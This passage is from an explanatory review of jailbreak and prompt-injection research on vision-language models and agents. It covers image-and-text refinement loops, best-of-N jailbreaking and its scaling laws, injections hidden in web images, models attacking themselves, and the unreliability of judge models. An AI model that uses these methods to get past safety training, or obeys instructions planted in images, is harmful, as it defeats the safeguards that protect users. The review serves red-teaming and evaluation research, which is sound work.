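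However, the image generator makes the search harder. The gradient method needs an unbroken chain of calculations from what the attacker changes to the target's answer. Here the attacker changes the words of a description and uses both the generator and the target as black boxes, so it can't calculate which change would help and has to use trial and error.

The generator is also random, so the same description can produce a good picture once and a bad one the next time. In the notation used earlier, the picture is really *I*ₖ = G(*d*ₖ, *z*ₖ), where *d*ₖ is the description and *z*ₖ is a random starting value. An attack can fail because the idea in *d*ₖ was bad, because the generator drew it badly, or because the target misread a good picture.

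If the image generator drew a description correctly 80 percent of the time, even a perfect idea would fail in one round out of five, and an attacker that judged ideas only by the target's response would sometimes discard it. If the generator redrew each wrong picture once, the target would receive a correct picture 96 percent of the time.

### Telling a bad idea from a bad picture

A consistency check compares the picture with its description before the attacker sends the picture to the target. If they don't match, the fault is in the drawing, and the attacker can redraw it without changing the idea or using a query to the target. If they match and the attack still fails, the cause is either the idea or how the target read the picture. Asking the target what the picture shows could help show which.

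| Cause of failure | Picture matches description? | Target describes picture correctly? | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | No | Not yet tested | The picture, with the same description |
| Reading | Yes | No | How the picture presents its content |
| Idea | Yes | Yes | The plan behind the attack |

The pink flower in the three-round example was a drawing failure.

Models do sometimes misread the image. Li and colleagues tested an earlier attack whose pictures take some skill to decipher. It succeeded 97.8 percent of the time on GPT-4o and never on the much weaker LLaVA-1.5. They attribute the difference to LLaVA's limited visual ability, so its 0 percent is weak evidence about its safety training.

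Attacks run the check at different stages. *VRSA* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and redraws the picture with a new random value if the score is too low. *Contextual Image Attack* (2025) also checks its plan before drawing, because words inside a finished picture are hard to correct.

Zhou and colleagues have a model inspect each picture and an editing tool repair it. When they removed this step, attacks on GPT-4o took more rounds and the highest attack success rate fell. The pictures and text also drifted from the original goal over the rounds, whereas they stayed close to it with the repairs. The repairs therefore seem to keep errors in the pictures from accumulating.

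Li and colleagues measured the effect of adding a checker to TreeTeaming, their system for exploring many attack strategies. The checker raised the attack success rate from 86.2 to 92 percent on Gemma 3 and from 78.8 to 87.6 percent on GPT-4o. Without the checker, attacks that didn't follow their intended strategy succeeded only 28.4 percent of the time on Gemma 3 and 14.6 percent on GPT-4o.

Some of that improvement may come simply from discarding weak attacks, which raises the average even if the remaining attacks are no better. On GPT-4o, discarding about 12 percent of the attacks would account for the whole increase if those attacks had the low success rate just given. In a separate sample of 200 cases, the checker rejected 7.5 percent, so discarding could explain much of the gain.

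A person also labelled those 200 cases. The checker wrongly rejected only three of the 173 attacks that followed their strategy, but it caught 12 of the 27 that did not. An attacker that relied on this checker would still attribute many failures to the strategy when a faulty image or text caused them.

### Images, text or both

*IDEATOR* also tested how much the pictures and texts in its attacks on MiniGPT-4 each contribute, by measuring each alone on 100 goals. The confidence intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, a standard method for percentages, and show the range of true success rates that would fit each result reasonably well.

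| Attack | ASR | 95% confidence interval | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 85% | 77–91% | 5.84 |
| Text alone | 86% | 78–91% | 7.46 |
| Both | 94% | 88–97% | 5.34 |

Image-only and text-only attacks differ by one goal, so the test can't show which is more effective. The advantage of using both is more convincing, but it rests on a difference of only eight goals from text alone and nine from images alone.

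The strength of this evidence depends on which goals succeeded under each attack, but *IDEATOR* reports only the totals. The combined attack may have succeeded on every goal that the text attack did, plus eight more. If the two attacks were equally effective, a result this one-sided would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But the totals would be the same if the combined attack had succeeded on 14 goals where text failed and failed on six where text succeeded. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. In that case, the true advantage over text could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 17 percentage points.

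The calculation covers only the choice of goals. All the results come from one weak target, and another run of the image generator might have changed some of them.

The comparison may also understate how well text attacks can work alone. The loop developed the pictures and texts as pairs, so some texts may have relied on their pictures. A loop that wrote text-only attacks from the start might have done better than 86 percent. The results also don't prove that a picture and a text strengthen each other in the same message. Trying the image attacks and then the text attacks separately would have succeeded on at least 86 goals, and on all 100 if at least one of the two worked for every goal.

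The researchers noticed that text and image attacks failed on different subjects. MiniGPT-4 was more likely to reject text attacks about crime, while image attacks worked less well for hate speech and self-harm. This suggests that images give the attacker another method when text fails, even if they are no more effective overall.

Successful image attacks took on average 1.62 fewer queries than successful text attacks, or 22 percent fewer. But these averages leave out failed attacks and cover different sets of goals. Without a measure of how much the query counts varied, it is also impossible to tell whether the difference is more than chance.

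### Image noise guided by feedback

In *Jailbreaks on Vision Language Model via Multimodal Reasoning*, Noheria and Yao (2026) tried to alter pixels without gradients. A VLM looked for the part of an image most likely to cause a refusal, and the system altered that part and queried the target again, for up to five rounds. A similar loop rewrote the text. The only target was Gemini 2.0 Flash, with its adjustable safety filters switched off. The tests used 1,558 image-text pairs from the VLGuard dataset and 530 from SPA-VL, half of them harmless pairs that served as a control.

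| ASR | No attack | Image noise only | Text rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL, harmful half | 10.6% | 14.0% | 49.8% | 52.1% |
| SPA-VL, harmless half | 6.4% | 10.2% | 35.1% | 32.8% |
| VLGuard, all pairs | 18.8% | 17.9% | 41.5% | 41.3% |

Nearly all of the increase came from the text. On the harmful half of SPA-VL, image noise alone raised the number of successes from 28 to 37 out of 265, an increase that could easily be chance. It raised the number on the harmless half by about as much, from 17 to 27. The ASR fell slightly on VLGuard.

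Noheria and Yao report that the noise made the VLM less likely to flag a picture as unsafe. But a picture that gets past a check won't necessarily get a harmful answer, and altering the dangerous part of the picture may also remove information the answer needs. They also didn't compare their noise with random noise, so even a clear increase would not have shown that the feedback helped.

The text result needs caution too. Rewriting raised the ASR on the harmless half of SPA-VL by almost 29 points but had no such effect on VLGuard's harmless pairs. A model gave each answer separate scores for how safe and how unsafe it was, and the researchers counted borderline cases as unsafe. Some of the apparent jailbreaks may therefore be harmless answers with borderline scores.

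### Images that reach agents

In all these experiments, the attacker sends the picture directly to the target. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, also receives pictures its user didn't choose. It may navigate a website by looking at screenshots, receive images in search results, or open a scanned document. A stranger who controls part of such a picture can put a prompt injection there. For instance, the owner of the gardening website could put the instruction about "purple" in a banner image instead of the page's text, so a filter that reads only text would miss it.

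Wallace and colleagues built visual test environments of this kind for GPT-Red, which can use an image generator and revise its picture several times but can submit only a finished image. The environment then restricts where that image goes:

- On a website, the attacker may change only a region chosen in advance, such as an advertisement or a block of user comments.
- In search results and retrieved documents, it may add an image or replace one. A replacement must preserve the facts, labels and figures that the agent needs for its original task.

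These limits keep the test realistic, since somebody who buys an advertisement doesn't control the rest of the page. They also stop the attacker from winning by making the task impossible. If GPT-Red could make a receipt unreadable, for example, the agent would fail to report the total even if it ignored every hidden instruction. Requiring GPT-Red to preserve the figures helps testers tell whether the agent followed a hidden instruction or just couldn't read the receipt.

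GPT-Red has had less training on images than on text so far, and Wallace and colleagues plan to expand it.

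## What do success rates show about the value of refinement?

An attacker allowed 21 queries can use them to try 21 unrelated attacks, to try one attack and revise it 20 times, or to do something in between. Each query is another chance to succeed, so a refinement loop can have a higher attack success rate (ASR) after three rounds than after one even if the revisions don't improve the attack. Refinement is useful only if a revised attack succeeds more often than a new one would have in its place.

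### Breadth and depth in IDEATOR

*IDEATOR* includes a test close to this one. On the 100 goals of the main test, the researchers varied breadth, which is the number of separate lines of attack, and depth, which is the number of rounds in each line. The numbers in brackets are the maximum number of queries per goal.

| | 1 line | 3 lines | 5 lines | 7 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 45% (1) | 64% (3) | 78% (5) | 85% (7) |
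| 2 rounds | 55% (2) | 76% (6) | 87% (10) | 92% (14) |
| 3 rounds | 68% (3) | 80% (9) | 90% (15) | 94% (21) |

Only one comparison between separate attempts and refinement uses the same number of queries. Three separate attempts reached 64 percent, and one attack with two revisions reached 68 percent, a difference of four goals. Separate attempts did better in the comparisons where the query counts were close but not equal. Five separate attempts reached 78 percent, while three lines of refinement with two rounds each reached 76 percent using six queries. Seven separate attempts reached 85 percent, while three lines with three rounds each reached 80 percent using up to nine.

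None of these gaps is large enough to trust. With 100 goals, the standard error of a success rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), which is about five percentage points when *p* is near 50 percent and 3.6 points at 85 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two three-query results are 54–73 and 58–76 percent. Both methods were tested on the same goals, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the gap could be due to chance even in the most favourable case, where refinement succeeded on all 64 goals that separate attempts did, plus four more. If the two methods were equally good, all four of those extra successes would still go to the same method one time in eight. Detecting a true four-point difference reliably would take about 2,200 goals per method if each method had its own set.

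In the table, revisions do not consistently get better with practice. With three, five or seven lines, the second revision succeeded on a smaller share of the remaining goals than the first. With three lines, for example, the share fell from 33 to 17 percent. The share rose only in the single line, where 55 goals were left after the first attempt. The first revision succeeded on 10 of them (18 percent), and the second on 13 of the remaining 45 (29 percent). This rise could suggest learning, because the easy goals drop out first and the later ones should be harder, but it may well be chance.

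The table gives no good evidence that MiniGPT-4 learned from its failures. It does show that both kinds of extra query help, and that fresh attempts were at least a reasonable use of extra queries.

### Why goals of unequal difficulty bend the curve

If every goal had the same 45 percent chance of success on each attempt, three independent attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.55³ = 83 percent of goals, and seven on 1 − 0.55⁷ = 98 percent. The actual figures were 64 and 85 percent. Differences in difficulty between goals are enough to explain the gap, though the attempts may also have resembled each other because one model wrote them all.

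Suppose 30 of the 100 goals succeed every time and each of the other 70 has a 20 percent chance per attempt. After *n* attempts the ASR is 0.3 + 0.7(1 − 0.8ⁿ).

| Separate attempts | Equal odds | 30 easy and 70 hard goals | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 44% | 45% |
| 3 | 83% | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 78% |
| 7 | 98% | 85% | 85% |

The first attempt succeeds on all the easy goals, so every later attempt is on a hard one. The numbers 30, 70 and 20 were picked to fit, and many other mixtures would fit about as well. But a group of easy goals is plausible, because MiniGPT-4 complied with 35 of the 100 requests when the researchers simply asked.

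*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which attackers had 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. ("Depth" refers to how an attack expresses a request, not to rounds of refinement.) On Gemma 2 9B, one defence stopped 95.6 percent of individual attempts. If each attempt had had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, attackers would have achieved about 99 of the goals, but they achieved only 10. A second defence stopped 99.8 percent of attempts, yet attackers achieved 12 goals, so it did no better against an attacker who kept trying.

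Refinement loops also sort goals by difficulty, since the easier ones tend to succeed first and leave the harder ones for later rounds. The success rate can therefore fall from round to round even if the revisions help, and a rising total doesn't prove that they do.

### Sequential queries against fresh ones

Wallace and colleagues made the comparison directly, at equal numbers of queries, while developing GPT-Red. The attacker in this experiment was an internal OpenAI language model that had not been trained to refuse requests. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from its context. The target was a model from the GPT-5 series. In each task, the target received a rule in a high-priority message, and the attacker had to write a lower-priority message that got the target to break it.

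In one condition, the attacker made *N* independent attempts (best-of-*N*). In the other, it made *N* queries in sequence, with the earlier attempts and their results in its context. After each query, the attacker could receive a detailed record of the target's response and feedback from judge models. A task counted as a success if any of the *N* attempts worked.

Both attackers succeeded more often with more queries. At the same number of queries, the sequential attacker had the higher attack success rate (ASR), and its lead grew as the number of queries increased.

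A guessing game shows how a lead like this can grow. A player trying to find a number between 1 and 1,000 needs at most ten guesses if told "higher" or "lower" after each one. Ten random guesses without feedback find the number about 1 percent of the time. But if the only reply is "no", feedback barely helps, because it only stops the player from repeating a guess.

Both methods made the same number of queries, but they may not have used the same amount of computation, because the sequential attacker had to read an ever longer record and could also write and run code to build its attacks. The experiment shows that feedback and tools together beat independent sampling, but it doesn't separate their effects. It also used only text.

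Several differences could explain why refinement did better here than in *IDEATOR*:

- **Feedback.** MiniGPT-4 received a picture and a response, which was often just a refusal. OpenAI's attacker could receive much more.
- **Budget.** *IDEATOR* stopped at three rounds, and Wallace and colleagues found the largest advantage at higher numbers of queries.
- **Attacker.** MiniGPT-4 may have been poor at turning a diagnosis into a better attack.
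- **Target.** Fresh attempts are hard to beat when each has a 45 percent chance. On a target that resists nearly all of them, a useful hint is worth more.
- **Noise.** *IDEATOR*'s image generator sometimes spoils good ideas, and a text-only attack avoids this.

Neither study varied these one at a time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

Other experiments also suggest that refinement adds little. *IDEATOR* was inspired by PAIR, a text-only refinement algorithm from 2023, and *LIAR* (2024) found that most of PAIR's success against GPT-3.5 came from sampling many first prompts. *LIAR* was promoting its own best-of-*N* attack, but the result is consistent with *IDEATOR*'s table. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around US criminal law, an attack that used only five techniques and no refinement did nearly as well as PAIR on every Gemini model tested.

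Other results favor refinement. *SIR* (2026) tested attacks on computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen. When both attackers had ten rounds, the one that used strategies drawn from failed attempts had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the one that didn't. Outside red teaming, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that an agent solved more security puzzles when it rewrote its own prompt after each failure than when it sampled the same number of fresh solutions.

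The results that favour refinement mostly come from settings where a failed attempt leaves a detailed record, while the unfavourable results mostly come from chat models that often reply with a refusal. This pattern is a guess based on a small number of studies.

### How far an attacker gets without learning

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that uses no feedback. The algorithm makes random superficial changes to a request until a version works or it reaches its limit on attempts. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking once in plain words worked for 0.6 percent of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Trying 100 random variations raised the success rate to 41 percent, and trying 10,000 raised it to 78 percent. The attack reached 89 percent on GPT-4o.

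They also put the requests into pictures whose appearance varied at random. After 7,200 attempts, the ASR was 25 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 33 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56 percent on GPT-4o and 88 percent on Claude 3 Opus. Text worked better than pictures on every model they compared. On GPT-4o, for instance, the ASR for text was 87 percent after the same number of attempts.

Variation mattered as well as repetition. On three leading text models, 500 varied attempts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 repeats of the plain request.

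Hughes and colleagues found that the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ *aN*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. If *b* is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the ASR. An attack that succeeds on 10 percent of requests would then reach 32 percent with ten times as many attempts, 56 percent with a hundred times and 75 percent with a thousand times. From the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the ASR at the full number of attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. For images, the error was 6.3 points.

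Many of the successes were luck. When Hughes and colleagues repeated a successful attack, it worked again about 30 percent of the time for text and 25 percent for images. They also asked models to describe lists of successful and failed attempts, and the models found no difference between them, so a critic would have had little information for improving the attacks. Refinement may still help with more meaningful attacks, because their failures may be more informative. But a refinement method that can't beat random variation at the same budget isn't worth the extra effort.

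### What the power law does and doesn't predict

The power law seems odd at first because, for a single request, the chance that *N* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from Hughes and colleagues in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found this exponential fall for each request.

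The slower curve appears only in the average. After many attempts, the
 requests that have not yet succeeded are those with a tiny *p*, and these slow the average's rise. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent *b* arises when the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). Llama 3 8B was an exception, but its results fit this explanation. Its ASR rose faster than a power law, and it had no such group of very hard requests, since every request succeeded within the budget.

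Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the idea into a forecasting method. They describe the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters *α* and *β*. For large *N* this gives:

ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − *CN*^(−*α*)

The constant *C* depends on *α* and *β*. A small *α* means that many requests rarely succeed, so the ASR rises slowly with more attempts. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random variation did worse than a more sophisticated attack on the first attempt but overtook it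 by the fifteenth.

More recently, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputed the power law itself. In tests on small open models, Biroli found that the exponent drifts as *N* increases, so failures fall faster at large budgets than a fixed power law would predict. This agrees with Hughes and colleagues' observation that their forecasts were too low for models with high final success rates. Others had reported a switch from a power law to exponential growth at large *N*, which Biroli attributes to small test sets. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once only a few are left, the average behaves like a single request.

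Biroli also states that the model doesn't describe iterative attacks such as PAIR. All these formulas assume that each new attempt on a goal comes from the same distribution as the last. Refinement is meant to change the odds of success between attempts, so although the curves can describe the competition, they can't forecast how often a refinement loop will succeed.

### The right baseline and the right goals

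The effect of a larger query budget depends on the attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that one attack on Claude Sonnet 4 had a success rate of 11.9 percent when each attempt was counted separately and 44 percent at its maximum number of queries. Another attack on the same model had rates of 1.7 and 2 percent.

Comparisons between methods sometimes ignore the number of attempts each method gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published result in which one attack succeeded 89 percent of the time on a Llama 2 model and its rival only 31 percent. The first attack was scored on the best of 392 responses, while its rival was scored on a single response. If each response had a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98 percent of the time.

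They then ran a test that most jailbreak studies leave out, sending Llama 2 7B each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times, at a setting that makes its word choice very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best reached 88 percent with roughly 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60 percent. The two experiments used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the sophisticated methods add very little to what repeated sampling achieves.

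*IDEATOR* also lacks a repeated-sampling baseline. Plain requests with no attack succeeded on 35 percent of goals, and the loop's first attempt succeeded on 45 percent. The full loop, which gets 21 chances, reached 94 percent. It is unknown how much of the rise from 45 to 94 percent would have come from repeating the plain request.

A high no-attack rate can also mean that some of the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests and found many that no reasonable policy would forbid, including a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. The earlier study had reported no-attack rates of 31 to 52 percent across its models. Answering a harmless question isn't a failure of safety training, so it shouldn't count as a success for an attack. Harmless requests probably inflate the 83 percent too, since it comes from the same set.

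Repeated attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that in an early version of one experiment, the prompt never changed and the target ran with randomness switched off, so all hundred attempts were identical. They now recommend counting how many distinct responses each goal produces. *IDEATOR*'s seven lines are less prone to this problem because the image generator introduces variation by itself, but seven different images can still express the same idea.

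### Judges that disagree

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored the same attacks with a keyword search and with a judge model. For attacks in less widely used languages, the average attack success rate was 96 percent with the keyword search and 2.7 percent with the judge model. In a separate experiment, they sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request. The keyword search counted every request as jailbroken, and the judge model counted half of them.

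Even judges that are better than keyword searches give conflicting results. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight evaluation methods on one labelled dataset. One method was right 80 percent of the time, but only 53 percent of the responses it flagged were real jailbreaks. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, a purpose-built classifier caught 97 percent of jailbreaks, far more than the general chat models did, but it also raised more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found that two judges differed by up to 40 percentage points on some of their results.

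Studies disagree partly about what counts as a successful attack. When Zhang and colleagues required a response to contain operationally useful details, the strongest attack's successes fell from 67 goals to 24 on one model and from 15 to one on another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, could not reproduce some published success rates and gives different success criteria as one reason. Human judges don't agree perfectly either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 95 percent agreement among the three experts in PAIR's comparison of judges.

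*LJ-Bench* reports a more reassuring result, in which four judge models gave similar patterns of scores for attacks on Gemini. Since all four were language models with the same grading instructions, they may have made some of the same mistakes.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors distort a comparison. Let *α* now stand for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result from one attempt per goal is:

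ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

If two models are equally easy to attack, with *α* = 50 percent, a judge that is 80 percent accurate on both can still make one look much safer than the other. If the judge catches 90 percent of successes and counts 30 percent of failures as successes on the first model, the reported ASR is 60 percent. If those rates are 76 and 16 percent on the second model, the reported ASR is 46 percent. The example is realistic, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varies a lot with the target model.

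The more attempts an attacker makes, the more likely the judge is to mistake a failure for a success. PAIR's judge, Llama Guard, wrongly flagged 7 percent of harmless cases. If a judge made such errors independently and the attacker never truly succeeded, there would be a false success on 20 percent of goals after three attempts each, and on 78 percent after 21. These figures are too high for most experiments, because real judges' errors aren't independent and flat refusals rarely fool a good judge. But they still give good reason to check successes by hand, as *IDEATOR* and Hughes and colleagues did. Hughes and colleagues found that false alarms had stopped the search early on some requests, which made success rates against a few models appear to reach a limit.

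Some of refinement's advantage over independent attempts may also come from fooling the judge. An attacker that receives the judge's score can learn what the judge scores highly, whereas independent attempts can fool it only by chance. Using tasks that code can check reduces this risk but does not remove it. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited ambiguous cases in which a reasonable reply technically broke a rule.

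### Selection in VLJailbreakBench

VLJailbreakBench, *IDEATOR*'s public benchmark, has 3,654 attacks based on 916 harmful requests in 12 subject areas. The easier set has one attack for each request and the harder set has about three. The scores below are for the versions of 11 models available in February 2025.

| Model | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.38% | 66.84% |
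| Qwen2-VL | 35.04% | 71.40% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 33.77% | 55.25% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 29.07% | 68.70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.53% | 64.94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20.63% | 71.44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.85% | 72.21% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 14.85% | 50.22% |
| GPT-4o | 8.52% | 46.31% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 7.97% | 47.95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.09% | 19.65% |

GPT-4o mini goes from joint seventh most vulnerable on the easier set to most vulnerable on the harder one. The harder attacks had all worked on it once already, so its 72.21 percent success rate partly reflects how the attacks were selected. Any other model used to select them would probably have ranked as more vulnerable too. The ranking of the other ten models is more informative, though it may still make models that differ from GPT-4o mini look less vulnerable than they are.

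More than a quarter of the attacks failed even on the model used to select them. A change in the model or the judge could be responsible, but the low repeatability that Hughes and colleagues measured would be enough to explain the failures. If researchers keep attacks because they worked once, they keep some that succeeded by chance and may fail when tested again.

The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, also scored its own responses.

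These percentages are also shares of attacks, not of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 19.65 percent on the harder set could mean that all three attacks worked on about a fifth of the requests, or that only one attack worked on each of nearly 59 percent of them. An attacker with three tries per request would succeed on far more requests in the second case. Because the benchmark's scores combine first attempts with refined ones, they don't show which kind of attack produced the successes.

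## Is a model the best judge of its own weaknesses?

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4V attack itself in 2023 because they supposed that a model understands its own safeguards better than an outsider does. This is plausible because a VLM that has learned to avoid "purple" stores what it learned in its weights, and asking it about a refusal might bring some of that out. An outsider has to infer it from the model's responses.

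### Three possible advantages

A critic might benefit from sharing the target's weights, having access to the failed session, or reading the target's written reasoning in that session. For example, if the VLM called the lavender "pink", its reasoning might include a note that the flower looked purple but another word would be safer.

Research on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states, offers a way to separate these advantages. In one experiment, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models guess the temperature, a setting for randomness, at which a sentence had been written. The guess came from the model that wrote the sentence and then reflected on it, from the same model in a new session with only the prompt and the sentence, or from a different model given the same two things. If the same model in a new session guesses better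 than the different model, shared weights may help. If the model guesses better in the original session than in a new one, having written the sentence in that session helps. Measuring the value of written reasoning also requires comparing sessions with and without it.

### GPT-4 explains its refusals

Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024) describe an early and much-cited self-attack, IRIS, in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*. IRIS works only in text and uses the same model as attacker and target. When the model refuses a request, it receives its refusal, explains it, and revises the request, for up to four rounds. In a second stage, the model makes its own answer more harmful.

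The test used 50 requests from AdvBench. One in-house annotator judged the results, after agreeing with the researchers on all 30 training examples. The attack succeeded on 98 percent of requests against GPT-4 and 92 percent against GPT-4 Turbo, with fewer than seven queries on average.

Self-explanation accounts for only part of this success. Without the second stage, the attack success rate was 68 percent on GPT-4 and 54 percent on GPT-4 Turbo, even with two independent trials per request. When Ramesh and colleagues gave the second stage a harmless answer instead of the loop's output, it still succeeded 50 percent of the time on GPT-4 and 80 percent on GPT-4 Turbo. An earlier paper reported 60 and 44 percent for PAIR, which used a different model as the attacker, so refinement by the target itself had at most a modest advantage over refinement by another model.

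The explanations may also have helped by preventing refusals. Ramesh and colleagues report that well-aligned models tended to reject a direct request to revise a failed attack, and that the explanation step prevented this. A model that cooperates after giving a wrong explanation will still do better than one that refuses.

Attacks developed on one GPT-4 version worked less well on the other. Attacks from GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 76 percent of the time on GPT-4, compared with 98 percent for GPT-4's own. Attacks from GPT-4 succeeded 78 percent of the time on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 92 percent for Turbo's own. Ramesh and colleagues call this a self-jailbreak effect. But the loop had revised each attack until its target stopped refusing, so the attacks would fit that target best whichever model had written them. A fairer test would let each version revise its attacks using the other's responses.

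### What shared weights are worth

Models can predict many of their own refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, in three wordings, and then sent the same requests in new sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93 percent, GPT-5.2 88.9 percent and Llama 3.1 405B 80 percent.

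The study did not test an outside predictor, which might have predicted refusals about as well as the models did. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm and reports that models refused 0.3 percent of requests at the middle level and 57 percent at the next level up. If they never refused requests at the two safest levels and always refused those at the most harmful level, an outsider could be right about 93 percent of the time by predicting refusal for the top two levels and compliance for the rest, without any of the model's self-knowledge.

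An attacker also cares most about borderline requests, which a model refuses only some of the time. The models' accuracy fell to between 56 and 79 percent on these requests.

A better comparison comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (this is a different Kang from the one who studied critics and proposers). They asked models for decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with an explanation. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it, the value of the explanation is:

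(*A*₁ − *A*₀)/(1 − *A*₀)

This is the share of the possible improvement that comes from the explanation. For example, if accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the value is one third.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The GPT-5 family scored 35.9 percent with its own explanations and 31.7 percent with another family's. Across the families, explanations from a different family provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

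Gemma 3, the only family that doesn't reason in writing first, had the smallest advantage, which suggests that shared weights alone help a little. But the decisions were mostly about medicine and business, and explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, the subject closest to safety training. For most of the models listed, between 6 and 9 percent of explanations misled every predictor, and for the smallest, up to 15 percent did.

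Researchers disagree about what causes such advantages. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model simply because the two differ. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts, but doesn't treat it as evidence that they are aware of how they process information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

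The dispute matters for red teaming because, if similarity is what counts, a closely related model might be nearly as good a critic as the target itself.

### Moving the critic into the failed session

Kang and colleagues tested the other two advantages. In each comparison, they used the same underlying model as target, critic and proposer and changed only which session did each job, so shared weights can't explain the differences.

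Kang and colleagues took their tasks from a benchmark that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, using four of its 14 domains: telecom, office workflow, customer relations and code. The benchmark places agents in simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal. A program then inspects the simulation, for example to check whether an unauthorised payment went through, so a fluent but empty answer doesn't count as a success. The attacks were either direct, where the agent's own user asked for something harmful, or indirect, through prompt injection.

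When the critic and the proposer were both separate from the target's session, the attack success rate (ASR) was 57.3 percent. It rose to 63.2 percent when the target's session wrote the criticism and a separate session still wrote the attacks, but fell to 46.2 percent when the target's session did both.

| Target and agent framework | Attack | External critic, external proposer | Self-critic, external proposer | Self-critic, self-proposer |
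|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | Direct | 42.5% | 43.5% | 38.1% |
| | Indirect | 26.8% | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct | 75.7% | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| | Indirect | 55.5% | 66.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Direct | 80.5% | 86.2% | 56.7% |
| | Indirect | 56.8% | 61.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct | 56.0% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| | Indirect | 37.8% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
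| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | Direct | 57.4% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
| | Indirect | 41.3% | 52.6% | 42.0% |

The self-critic with an external proposer did best in every row. Overall, self-criticism added 7.4 points for indirect attacks and 2.9 for direct ones. Kang and colleagues expected the larger gain for indirect attacks, since an injection more often fails because of a detail that a critic outside the session may not have received.

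The GPT-5.5 rows are from a later test on a selected subset of tasks. Only first place carried over from GPT-5.1, although Kang and colleagues write that the ordering of the three arrangements did. The self-proposer came last every time on GPT-5.1, but on GPT-5.5 it beat the fully external arrangement in three settings out of four, and replacing it with an external proposer gained only 2.4 to 10.6 points. The GPT-5.5 results are therefore still good evidence for self-criticism, but weaker evidence against self-proposal.

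The study compared the target as a critic only with another session of the same model, so it doesn't establish that the target is "its own best critic", as the title says. A stronger model, or one from another company, might be a better critic than either.

### The session or the record?

To find out which part of the session helped, Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning, kept the rest of the interaction, and still used an external proposer.

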